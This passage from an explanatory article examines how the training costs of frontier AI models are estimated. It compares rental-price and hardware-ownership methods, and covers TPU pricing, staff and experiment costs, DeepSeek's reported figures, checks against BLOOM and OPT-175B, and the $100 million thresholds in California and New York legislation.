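|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chips | 44% | $18 million (45%) |
| Rest of the servers | 29% | $12 million (30%) |
| Network between servers | 17% | $7 million (17%) |
| Electricity | 9% | $3 million (8%) |

Multiplying the number of chips by their retail price would miss about half of the hardware cost. For GPT-4's cluster, it would give $375 million instead of $770 million.

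In these averages, the split of hardware cost among chips, servers and network comes mostly from assumptions. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the network accounts for 19 percent of the hardware cost of every cluster, and they took the ratio of servers to chips from three Nvidia products. Actual clusters could differ, and the researchers note that the network's share changes with the cluster's size and layout. The electricity share rests on more specific information, because they calculated it from each model's chip type and chip-hours.

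### Google's chips had no purchase price

The ownership method starts from a purchase price, and Google's TPUs had none because Google did not sell them during the years the study covers. Google designed the chips for its own use and rented some of them out through its cloud service. An earlier Epoch AI study by Cottier, *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, left TPU-trained systems out of one of its two methods. Leaving them out again would have removed some of the largest models, including Gemini Ultra.

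Cottier and colleagues instead made a low estimate and a high one. The low estimate is the cost of manufacturing a TPU. They started with the cost of parts and manufacturing for an Nvidia H100 cluster, which they put at $8,665 per chip. They scaled that down to the speed of each TPU version, adjusted for its age, and removed the share for the rest of the server. For the TPU v4, released in 2021, the result was about $2,200. This is probably too low, because it omits the cost of designing the chip and the fee paid to Broadcom, which helps Google develop it. Google also makes fewer TPUs than Nvidia makes GPUs, so the fixed costs per chip are higher.

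The high estimate is the price a TPU might have sold for. The researchers took the prices of Nvidia chips with similar specifications from around the same time, adjusted them for speed and date, and arrived at about $12,100 for the TPU v4. This is probably more than the chip cost Google, because Nvidia's prices include its profit.

The two estimates differ by a factor of 5.5. Cottier and colleagues took the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product and differs from each by the same factor. It comes to $5,176 for the TPU v4 and between $5,000 and $5,500 for every other version. With servers and network, a TPU v4 then costs about $10,400, a third of the A100's $30,600, although its peak speed is about nine-tenths of the A100's. Some of that advantage must be real, since Google doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin. How much is real depends almost entirely on where the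 chip's true cost lies between $2,200 and $12,100.

Outsiders may eventually have better evidence of TPU prices. Alphabet, Google's parent company, delivered TPUs to customers' own data centers for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, but didn't name the customers or disclose the terms (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). By October, Meta had TPUs running in its data centers (Tom's Hardware, *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*). OpenAI said the same month that it planned to buy them, and Oracle became the first large cloud company besides Google to offer them for rent (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Google's TPU Moment*). A published sale price would let estimators drop the geometric mean for the newer versions. It would help less with Gemini Ultra, because the chips now on sale are several years newer than the ones Google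 had in 2023.

### Gemini Ultra's two prices

Gemini Ultra cost $30 million to train by the ownership method, less than GPT-4 at $40 million. At rental prices, Stanford HAI estimates that Gemini Ultra cost more than GPT-4, at $191.4 million compared with $78.4 million.

| | Training computation | Rental price | Ownership cost | Rental ÷ ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $78 million | $40 million | 2.0 |
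| Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | $191 million | $30 million | 6.4 |

At rental prices, 10^18 FLOP cost about $3.70 for GPT-4 and $3.80 for Gemini Ultra. Google Cloud and Microsoft were competing for the same customers, so similar prices are to be expected. Gemini Ultra's total rental cost is higher because Google used more than twice as much computation. By ownership, 10^18 FLOP cost about $1.90 for GPT-4 but only $0.60 for Gemini Ultra, mostly because of the $5,176 chip.

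Assuming that a tenth of the $30 million is electricity, the high estimate of $12,100 per chip would raise Gemini Ultra's ownership cost to about $66 million, well above GPT-4's, and the low estimate would reduce it to about $15 million. If OpenAI used 20,000 A100s, as SemiAnalysis later reported, instead of 25,000, GPT-4's run cost about $32 million, almost the same as Gemini Ultra's $30 million. The ownership figures therefore don't establish which run cost more, but they do support the weaker claim that Google got its computation for less than a cloud customer would have paid.

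Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices gave costs about twice as high as ownership did, across all the frontier models for which they had both figures. Part of the difference is the cloud company's profit, but the rental price also covers the building, its staff and the hours when no customer is using the chips. An owner pays for these too, but the ownership method leaves them out, so the actual cost to a developer with its own data center probably lies between the two figures.

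### Matching the price to the developer

Cottier and colleagues recommend the ownership method for frontier models wherever the data allow it, because the developers seldom pay public cloud prices. Most own their hardware or have a private agreement with a company that does. The advice is sound for Google and Meta, which run their own data centers. It is harder to apply to OpenAI because Microsoft supplied the hardware for its models. The $40 million figure for GPT-4 is therefore an estimate of what the training run cost the two companies together. OpenAI's own bill depended on its contract with Microsoft and could have been higher or lower.

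A renter's real cost is the price in its contract. When that price is unknown, a typical market rate is the best substitute. Epoch AI still used one to calculate the cost of training GPT-4.5 from its estimates of the cluster and the length of the run. Universities and startups also need rental prices to work out what training would cost them, because they can't get Google's chips at Google's cost.

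Owners sometimes have reason to use the rental price as well. A company can't rent out its chips while it is training a model on them, so when customers are waiting, the lost rent is part of what the model cost. Google faced this choice in 2026. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that sales of TPUs would depend partly on "the allocation needs we have for frontier model development", as Ghoshal reports. For a company in that position, depreciation and electricity understate what it gives up by training a model. If the chips would otherwise have stood idle, depreciation and electricity overstate the loss, since the hardware would have lost most of the same value anyway.

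Combining Stanford HAI's figure for Gemini Ultra with the ownership estimate for GPT-4 would suggest that Google spent nearly five times as much as OpenAI. The opposite combination would make GPT-4 two and a half times as expensive as Gemini Ultra. Readers can easily mix the two sets of figures by accident, because they come from the same researchers but circulate separately. Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2024), for example, republishes only the ownership figures.

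Those figures are in 2023 dollars, and Stanford HAI adjusted its rental estimates for inflation too. Li's $4.6 million estimate for GPT-3 is in 2020 dollars. American consumer prices rose by about 18 percent from 2020 to 2023, so his estimate equals about $5.4 million in 2023 dollars. Stanford HAI's figure for GPT-3 is $4.3 million. If it used the 3.5 million chip-hours implied by OpenAI's measured speed, it priced a V100 at about $1.22 an hour after adjusting for inflation, less than the rate Li considered the cheapest on the market.

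## Adding experiments, failed runs and staff

The estimates so far cover only the final training run. Adding experiments, failed runs and staff raises the estimate for GPT-4 from about $40 million to between $140 million and $190 million. A competing estimate, based on OpenAI's total spending, is $500 million.

### Computation outside the final run

Developers test ideas on small models first, because a mistake in a full-size run can waste months of chip time. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a newsletter article by a researcher at the American institute Ai2, describes the usual practice as thousands of runs on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Post-training needs trial runs too, and Ai2's researchers trained about 1,000 versions of their model Tülu 3 before settling on a method.

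*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another open model, gives figures for one such search. In one stage of post-training, the developers didn't know the best learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters. They tried four rates, each on 256 chips for 36 hours:

4 × 256 × 36 = 36,864 chip-hours.

One run takes 9,216 chip-hours, which costs about $18,000 at $2 an hour. An estimate based on a single successful run would include only that amount, but the whole search cost about $74,000 at the same rate. In another stage, a search that needed about 18 hours of computing took several days because the cluster was unstable. The developers reported elapsed time because they thought a single dollar figure would be less representative of the resources involved.

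Cottier and colleagues account for this work with a multiplier, the computation for the whole project divided by the computation for the final run. Their evidence comes from four cases:

| Case | Total computation ÷ final run |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, counting only its smaller versions | at least 1.14 |
| Meta's AI work as a whole | at least 1.5 |
| OPT-175B | about 2 |
| BLOOM | about 2.7 |

The GPT-3 figure is a minimum because OpenAI's published details cover the smaller versions, which took 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 14 percent of the main run, but not failures or other experiments. The Meta figure comes from an estimate that the company used half as much computation on experiments as on training. It is also a minimum, because "training" there includes some tuning and retraining. The Meta team that built OPT-175B, an attempt to replicate GPT-3, put the total cost at roughly twice that of the largest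 run. For BLOOM, about 63 percent of the computation went to smaller models.

Cottier and colleagues chose a range of 1.2 to 4 from these cases, with 90 percent confidence. The upper end allows for several large experiments before the final run. They assumed a log-normal distribution, which puts the median at the square root of 1.2 × 4, or about 2.2.

That median may be too low for a developer trying something new. The OPT team was copying a design that OpenAI had already shown to work, so it had less to find out. Also, none of the four cases involves a model close to GPT-4's size.

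Multiplying GPT-3's amortized hardware cost of $1.8 million by 2.2 gives $4 million, which matches the study's figure. For GPT-4, the same multiplier raises the cost from $37 million to $81 million, a little less than the study's $90 million.

### Paying researchers and engineers

Developers don't publish the payroll for a model, but they often list the people who worked on it. Cottier and colleagues used these lists to estimate

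staff cost = contributors × share of full-time work × yearly pay × years of development.

The share of full-time work is the hardest of these to know, because someone on the list may have spent two years on the model or helped for a few weeks. For most models, the researchers assumed that a contributor worked between 5 and 80 percent of full time, with a median of 20 percent. Google's paper on Gemini sorts its 941 contributors by role, so for Gemini Ultra the researchers set a different share for each role, with only about 1 percent for the 428 people in the lowest category.

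The pay estimate averages data on Google software engineers with data on AI staff across companies. Base salaries were between $140,000 and $160,000 a year, and company shares added $35,000 to $490,000. With taxes and benefits, the median was $330,000. The estimate covers managers as well as researchers and engineers.

GPT-4 has 284 listed contributors. At the median share of working time, they amount to about 57 full-time people, who cost about $19 million a year. If development took two years, the staff cost about $37 million. With $90 million for hardware and about $7 million for electricity, the total is $134 million, and staff account for 28 percent of it.

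That rough calculation falls just outside the range in the study. For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues found that staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the development cost, hardware 47 to 64 percent and electricity 2 to 6 percent. If staff pay excludes company shares, the staff portion falls to between 19 and 33 percent. GPT-4's hardware cost $90 million, which implies a total of $140 million to $190 million. GPT-3's hardware cost $4 million, which implies a total of about $6 million to $9 million.

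The staff share barely changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the number of contributors rose from 25 to 284. Gemini Ultra has the highest share, 49 percent, which Cottier and colleagues consider unusual. Google's own chips make the hardware cheap, and the long list of contributors may inflate the staff cost even when each person is counted at 1 percent of full time.

These shares can be compared with recent accounts from MiniMax and Z.ai. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research computing in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in the first half of the year. Staff therefore made up 25 percent of the total at MiniMax and 28 percent at Z.ai. Both companies mainly rent their computing, which costs about twice as much as owning it for frontier models. Halving their computing bills would raise the staff shares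 to 40 and 44 percent, well inside the study's range. These payrolls also include people who don't do research, so the shares for research staff alone are somewhat lower.

### The $500 million estimate for GPT-4

Soon after GPT-4's release, an analyst estimated from OpenAI's overall spending that the model had cost about half a billion dollars. According to leaked projections, the company expected to spend $416 million on computing and data and $89 million on staff in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4. A rough calculation of the price of the hardware also gave about half a billion dollars.

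The analyst defined cost as the full purchase price of the hardware plus running expenses during the model's development. By this definition, about 80 percent of the cost of a frontier model is hardware, 18 percent is staff and 2 percent is power. The staff share is OpenAI's staff spending divided by the sum of the two leaked figures, so it describes the whole company in 2022 and isn't independent evidence about GPT-4.

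A commenter objected that the estimate was about seven times the cost of the final run, which the analyst had put at $60 million at rental prices. That would mean 86 percent of the computing money went to tests before the run. The commenter could accept a factor of two or perhaps three, but found seven "wild". The commenter also argued that OpenAI would keep the chips after training GPT-4, so part of their cost should be assigned to later work. In the commenter's example, OpenAI buys 25,000 A100s for $375 million and uses them for six months of testing, three of training and nine of answering users. Half of the price, or $188 million, would then count toward the cost of GPT-4.

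The analyst replied that the choice of method depended on the question. Someone who wants to train a frontier model without outside help has to raise the full price of the hardware, and a company that buys it is betting that the model will earn the money back. The analyst also doubted that anyone could predict the resale value of used chips, because it depends on how profitable AI turns out to be. A used A100 might turn out to be worth more than OpenAI paid for it. Another commenter pointed out that a company can rarely move its chips straight from training to other work without leaving some idle, so the real cost is always higher than depreciation alone.

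The objection is right about the accounting. The $500 million is a reasonable estimate of the hardware's acquisition cost, and even a low one, since Cottier and colleagues put the cluster at $800 million. It is too high as a development cost because it assigns the hardware's whole value to one model. The leaked spending of $416 million doesn't justify it either. OpenAI relied on Microsoft's hardware, so that sum was mostly for a year of computing, which included everything else the company did in 2022.

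The commenter's figure of $375 million also needs correcting, because it leaves out the servers and network, which bring the price to about $770 million. But the chips still have some value after 18 months. At the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues use, the cluster would lose about $300 million in that time. Half of that is $150 million, which is within a factor of two of their $90 million for GPT-4's hardware.

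The commenter's doubts about a factor of seven have held up less well, because OpenAI's spending in 2024 implies an even larger factor for the company as a whole. For GPT-4, though, the entire leaked budget of $416 million for computing and data would have paid for only about five final runs at Stanford HAI's rental price of $78 million each. The factor could be above five only if OpenAI did much of the work before 2022 or paid Microsoft less than that price.

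### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The best-known training cost comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 the company released V3, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the chip-hours for each stage and prices them at $2:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
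|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer passages | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with the same computing speed but slower connections between chips. DeepSeek describes the 2,048 chips as its own cluster, so the $2 is an assumed rental price and the total is what the run would have cost on rented chips. The chips alone would have cost $61 million to buy at $30,000 each, the market price Interconnects gives for an H100. The total also includes almost no wasted work because, unusually, DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model.

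DeepSeek stated in the report that the costs excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see how much it contributes.) DeepSeek also used a model from its R1 series to help improve V3's reasoning. Neither the total nor the 5,000 hours of post-training includes the training of that model.

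In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it made by applying reinforcement learning to the base version of V3. The low reported cost of its models then became worldwide news, and investors sold technology stocks. Some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated the cost of V3. Epoch AI checked the figure by counting operations:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

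The H800s needed to run at only about 23 percent of their peak 8-bit speed to perform that much arithmetic in the reported chip-hours. Epoch AI considered this unspectacular and found no evidence of underreporting. If anything, the reported chip-hours were high for a model of this design.

Before DeepSeek disclosed what it cost to turn V3 into R1, Epoch AI put the figure at about $1 million, an estimate that relied on a guess about how many practice questions the model worked on at each step. DeepSeek published its own figure in September 2025, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). It was $294,000, less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate.

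An updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks the amount down. DeepSeek first used 512 H800s for about 198 hours (101,000 chip-hours) to train R1-Zero, a trial version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. Creating example answers took another 5,000 chip-hours, and training R1 itself took 41,000. At $2 per chip-hour, the total of 147,000 costs $294,000. The breakdown doesn't include DeepSeek's earlier work trying the method on a smaller model with A100s.

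Many readers took this as the whole cost of R1. CTV News reported that DeepSeek had spent $294,000 on training the model, "much lower than figures reported for U.S. rivals". TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* contrasted that figure with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training the company's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI because R1 was built on V3, and the $294,000 excludes the roughly $6 million spent on that base model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out. Altman gave no details, but his remark fits the development cost that Cottier and colleagues calculate for GPT-4 much better than their $40 million for the final run.

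The strongest criticism of the $6 million figure came from Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) in the SemiAnalysis article *DeepSeek Debates*. They called it "wrong" as a cost for the model and compared using it that way to treating one item on a bill of materials as the price of the whole product. They believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They estimated the total cost of the company's servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They were more confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

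These numbers don't contradict DeepSeek's. The $5.6 million is the rental value of 2,048 chips for less than two months, and the $1.6 billion is the purchase price of everything the two companies were thought to have. High-Flyer also used the chips for trading, and DeepSeek used them to serve customers and develop other models. Patel and colleagues were right that nobody could have built V3 from nothing for $6 million. One of its main innovations, a way of reducing the memory that attention needs, took a team several months to develop. They also argued that DeepSeek had left out the computation for R1 because the number would reveal more chips than it had suggested, but the amount DeepSeek later disclosed was small.

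V3's development cost lies between these extremes. Interconnects estimated that the pretraining experiments probably took two to four times the reported computation, which would cost $11 million to $22 million at the same price. The V3 report has 139 technical authors. Using Cottier and colleagues' figures for pay and share of time, these staff would cost about $9 million a year, though the pay data come mostly from American employers. The experiments, a year of staff and the final run total $26 million to $37 million, about five to seven times the published figure. Interconnects also estimated, with wide error bars, that all of DeepSeek's operations cost closer to $500 million a year, which covers every model and project the company worked on.

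### What company accounts add

Estimates for single models depend on a guess about how much experimentation each one needed. Company accounts don't require this guess because they include all research spending. Epoch AI used reports about OpenAI's finances to break down its 2024 computing spending. The reports listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research computing, which OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which would mean $2 billion of research computing in 2024 and $5 billion for research and development in total.

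Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced from the spring of 2024 to the spring of 2025. GPT-4.5 was by far the largest, at about $390 million based on the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for cluster size, run length and rental price. The final runs together cost about $480 million, or 9.6 percent of the $5 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost of its research computing over three years instead of two, the total would be $6 billion and the share 8 percent.

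Denain and Wu made the same comparison for MiniMax and Z.ai, using their stock market filings:

| Company | Period | Research computing | Share for final runs | Research computing ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

MiniMax's share is especially uncertain. About 40 percent of its estimated spending on final runs went to one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12 percent, but that figure is too low because the company's spending still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed amount leaves out research run on its own hardware.

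All three ratios are above 4, the upper end of the range that Cottier and colleagues use. Part of the gap arises because the multiplier is supposed to cover only the work on one model, while a company's research budget also pays for work on later models, models it never releases, and ideas that lead nowhere. The ratios are also in dollars, and a dollar buys fewer FLOP in experiments than in final runs because, as Denain and Wu note, experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. A developer who wants to stay at the frontier still has to pay for the failed ideas, so it should expect to spend far more than 2.2 times the cost of its final runs.

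OpenAI's audited accounts, which became public in June 2026, give the most reliable totals. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports from these documents that the company spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. The *Financial Times* verified the documents, and *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) cites the newspaper's own figure of about $19 billion for 2025.

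In 2025, $10.59 billion of the research spending, or 55 percent, went to Microsoft. Zitron believes this was most likely for training models. The other $8.6 billion includes researchers' pay but could also include computing from other suppliers, so staff accounted for at most 45 percent. For 2024, subtracting Epoch AI's figure of $5 billion for computing leaves $2.8 billion, or 36 percent, for staff and everything else. This split is rough because the $5 billion comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended.

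The accounts also show that the cost of a final run can fall while the cost of development rises. Epoch AI had projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research computing in 2025, but OpenAI paid more than that to Microsoft alone. GPT-5, released that year, probably had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it likely that GPT-5 took more computation to develop once the experiments are included.

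## Checking an estimate and knowing its error

Outsiders can check a cost estimate only when a developer has disclosed both the hardware it used and some record of what the run cost. Cottier and colleagues found these disclosures for two large language models, the BigScience research collaboration's BLOOM and Meta's OPT-175B. On the most likely reading of the records, the estimates are within a factor of three of the reported costs, but the reported costs are partly estimates too.

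### BLOOM's grant

BigScience trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, so it paid no rental fee. The closest thing to a price is the value of the computing time granted by two French research agencies, an estimated €3 million according to Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022).

Cottier and colleagues list 1.16 million A100-hours for BLOOM's final training run, which they estimate cost $2 million at rental prices and $0.8 million to $0.9 million by the ownership method. The 1.16 million is the planned budget, 384 chips for 18 weeks, which appears in Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*. The run finished early, and Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, count 1,082,990 chip-hours,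 about 7 percent fewer.

The larger problem is that BigScience also ran many experiments. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the grant covered the whole project, so they used the project's energy accounts to work out the final run's share. The final run used 433,196 of about 1,163,000 kilowatt-hours, or 37 percent. A trial model with 104 billion parameters used another 23 percent. Thirty-seven percent of the grant is €1.1 million, or about $1.2 million, which lies between the two estimates.

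Energy is an imperfect guide to cost, though. Luccioni and colleagues estimated it by multiplying chip-hours by each chip's maximum rated power (400 watts for an A100) rather than metering each run. Of the project's 3.46 million chip-hours, 2.2 million were on older V100s. A V100 draws about three-quarters as much power as an A100 but has only two-fifths of its peak speed. Splitting the grant in proportion to energy therefore assigns more of it to the V100 experiments than splitting it by computing capacity would.

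| How to divide the €3 million | Final run's share | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| By chip-hours | 31% | $1.0 million |
| By energy | 37% | $1.2 million |
| By peak computing capacity | 51% | $1.6 million |
| Whole grant to the final run | 100% | $3.2 million |

The last row is a real possibility, because Hugging Face mentions the grant only in connection with the final run. If it is right, the rental estimate is almost 40 percent too low, and the ownership estimate is about a quarter of the true figure. The other three rows fall between the two estimates.

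The table also affects the multiplier for experiments. The ratio of 2.7 between BLOOM's total computation and that of its final training run is the inverse of 37 percent, which *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the model, describes as a share of carbon emissions, not computation. Measured by computing capacity, the ratio would be about 2.

Even the people running the BLOOM project were unsure what it cost. The model's download page at first put the cost of training at the equivalent of $7 million to $15 million. *Training cost estimate*, an edit by project member teven, cut that by a factor of about three, to between $2 million and $5 million "in cloud computing (including preliminary experiments)".

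### OPT-175B's logbook

Meta published the logbook that its engineers kept while they trained OPT-175B. From it, Cottier and colleagues took a running time of 793.5 hours and a price of $2,500 an hour for the cluster:

793.5 × $2,500 = $1.98 million.

Their rental estimate is $1.5 million, about 25 percent too low. Their ownership estimate is $0.7 million, 65 percent too low.

The rental estimate is probably off because of the hourly rate. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports using 992 A100s, so $2,500 an hour comes to $2.52 per chip-hour. The $1.5 million estimate comes to $1.91 over the same number of chip-hours. Neither rate is unusual for the time, and $2,500 looks like a round number an engineer used for a quick calculation.

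The number of hours is also uncertain. The 793.5 hours amount to 33 days, but the run lasted from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022, which *OPT-175B*, a set of online notes about the model, counts as 63 calendar days. According to Zhang and colleagues, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 servers. At times the loss began to climb, and the team had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. If Meta paid $2,500 an hour for all 63 days, the run cost $3.8 million, nearly twice the figure in the comparison.

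We can also use OPT-175B to check the calculation of chip-hours. *OPT-175B* reports that the run took 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP. At the 147 trillion FLOP/s per chip that Zhang and colleagues report, 992 chips would need 819 hours, which is within about 3 percent of the logbook's figure. The short formula is less accurate because it gives only 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as for GPT-3. At the same speed, the chips would finish that in 600 hours.

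The likely reason is a technique called gradient checkpointing. To save memory, the program discards many intermediate results from the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. This can add as many as two operations per parameter per token, which would raise the 6 in the formula to 8 and the total to 4.2 × 10^23. Le Scao and colleagues call the count without recomputation "model FLOP" and the count with it "hardware FLOP". Dividing a model FLOP count by a speed measured in hardware FLOP underestimates the chip-hours, in this case by about a quarter.

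### How much two small runs can confirm

The comparisons for BLOOM and OPT-175B mainly test the last step of an estimate, converting chip-hours into dollars, because the developers of both models disclosed the hardware and running time. The chip-hours for GPT-4 come from an unconfirmed leak, which neither comparison can verify.

The two runs were also small. GPT-4 took more than 50 times as many A100-hours as either, and a customer that large negotiates its own price. Neither model used Google's TPUs, whose cost is the least certain input in the method. The comparisons also leave out staff costs.

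OPT-175B's cost is a rental price, so the ownership method was bound to give a lower figure. Its estimate was 65 percent lower, a wider gap than usual between the two methods, but that doesn't show that ownership figures mismeasure what a run used up. Rental estimates seem to be accurate to within a factor of two for A100 runs of about a million chip-hours.

### The stated error ranges

Cottier and colleagues also worked out how wrong their estimates might be. They gave each input a range of plausible values, drew from those ranges at random and looked at how far the resulting costs spread around the median. The true cost should lie within these multiples of the estimate 90 percent of the time:

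| Estimate | Models trained on GPUs | Models trained on TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price of the cluster | 0.5 to 2 | 0.2 to 4 |
| Hardware value used up, plus electricity | 0.3 to 4 | 0.2 to 5 |

Two inputs cause most of the spread. Cottier and colleagues consider their chip-hours accurate to within a factor of 3, and their chip prices to within a factor of 2 for GPUs and 4 for TPUs. If both GPU inputs were at their limits in the same direction, the estimate would be off by a factor of 6. That seldom happens when the errors are independent, so the combined factor is smaller. For log-normal errors it is

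exp(√((ln 3)² + (ln 2)²)) ≈ 3.7,

which agrees with the upper limit of 4 in the table. The same calculation for TPUs gives 5.9, a little more than the study's 5.

The other inputs matter much less. Cottier and colleagues tried depreciation rates from 0.10 to 0.18 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.14, and average costs changed by 15 percent or less. Changing their assumptions about when developers got the chips and started training changed costs by 10 percent at most. A better depreciation formula would therefore improve an estimate far less than a reliable count of chip-hours.

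The estimate for GPT-4 is $40 million, with a range of $12 million to $160 million. The estimate for Gemini Ultra is $30 million, with a range of $6 million to $150 million. The ranges overlap almost completely, and neither accounts for differences in definition, such as the usual gap between estimates based on owning hardware and those based on renting it.

### From $40 million to $800 million for GPT-4

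Published figures for GPT-4 differ by a factor of 20, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Against $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Hardware value used up by the final run, plus electricity | Below |
| $57–63 million | Final run at about $1 per chip-hour | Below |
| $78 million | Final run at Stanford HAI's estimated rental rate | Below |
| $161–292 million | Final run at Amazon's and Microsoft's list prices, reserved for a year or on demand | Above |
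| $140–190 million | All computation for the model, valued by ownership, plus research staff | Above |
| $500 million | An analyst's figure for the hardware's full price plus running expenses | Above |
| $800 million | Purchase of the whole cluster | Above |

The estimates of $40 million, $140 million to $190 million, and $800 million are compatible because Cottier and colleagues produced them by applying three definitions of cost to the same hardware. The rental estimates are compatible with these too, since they are based on nearly the same number of chip-hours and differ from one another mainly in the price per hour.

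The $500 million and $800 million figures do conflict, because both include the full price of the hardware. But given the error range for a GPU cluster, the true purchase price could be anywhere from $400 million to $1.6 billion, so either figure could be right.

The only figure from OpenAI itself comes from a remark by Sam Altman. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reports that he "vaguely pegged" the cost of training GPT-4 at "more than" $100 million. At an MIT event in April 2023, a questioner had asked whether it cost $100 million, and Altman confirmed only that it cost more.

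Altman's answer fits the development cost, but it could also describe OpenAI's computing bill without staff. Multiplying the $78 million rental estimate by 2.2 to include experiments gives about $170 million. If he meant the final run alone, OpenAI must have paid more than $1.75 per chip-hour for the reported 57 million hours, which is possible but above the rate large buyers described at the time. The remark doesn't rule out the $40 million estimate, whose range extends to $160 million.

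### A $100 million line in law

How training cost is defined had legal consequences when lawmakers in two American states used a $100 million threshold to decide which models to regulate. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required safety plans and outside audits from developers of the largest models. Until 2027, it would have covered a newly trained model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to calculate the cost from their reasonable assessment of "the average market prices of cloud compute" at the start of training.

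That wording excludes most of the figures for GPT-4, including depreciation, the purchase price of the cluster, researchers' pay and whatever OpenAI paid Microsoft. Only the rental figures count, and they fall on both sides of the $100 million threshold. GPT-4 used 57 million chip-hours, so its cost crosses the threshold at $1.75 an hour. The run cost $86 million at the $1.50 that large buyers reported and $161 million at Microsoft's one-year list price of $2.83. A developer could have defended either rate as a market price.

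In GPT-4's case the choice would have made no difference, because both conditions had to hold. Its estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is only about a fifth of the 10^26 that the bill required, so SB 1047 would not have covered a model like GPT-4 at any price. (The same estimate puts it above the EU's line of 10^25.)

The dollar test would have mattered more for newer hardware. Suppose a developer trains a model with exactly 10^26 FLOP on H100s at 40 percent utilization and $2 an hour. With 16-bit numbers, the run takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. With 8-bit numbers, it takes half the chip-hours, costs $69 million and is exempt from the law. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed dollar limit exempts larger and larger runs. Some supporters of such a limit would see that as its purpose, since it exempts developers with modest budgets. But it also ties a model's legal status to chip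 prices, which have no direct connection to what the model can do.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. One of his objections was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, used a similar test. A model counted as a frontier model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the computation cost more than $100 million, again at cloud prices. For models trained on a frontier model's output, the cost threshold was $5 million. The act imposed duties on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computation to train frontier models.

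Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amended version follows SB 53, the law that California adopted in place of SB 1047. New York's amended act keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the training-cost test, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Accountants measure revenue by settled rules, so a company has much less room to dispute whether those duties apply to it. But a well-funded developer with nothing yet to sell can train a very large model and still fall below the revenue limit.

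### Questions to ask of a reported cost

- **Which cost is it?** It may be a rental price, the hardware value used up, the purchase of a cluster or a whole project's budget.
- **What did the developer already have?** DeepSeek's figure for R1, for example, left out the base model.
- **Where do the chip-hours come from?** A developer's own count is best. A leak or an estimate based on benchmark scores can be wrong by a factor of several.
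- **What price per chip-hour does the total imply?** Divide the cost by the chip-hours. For an A100 in 2022, anything far outside $1 to $5 suggests a mistake or a different definition.
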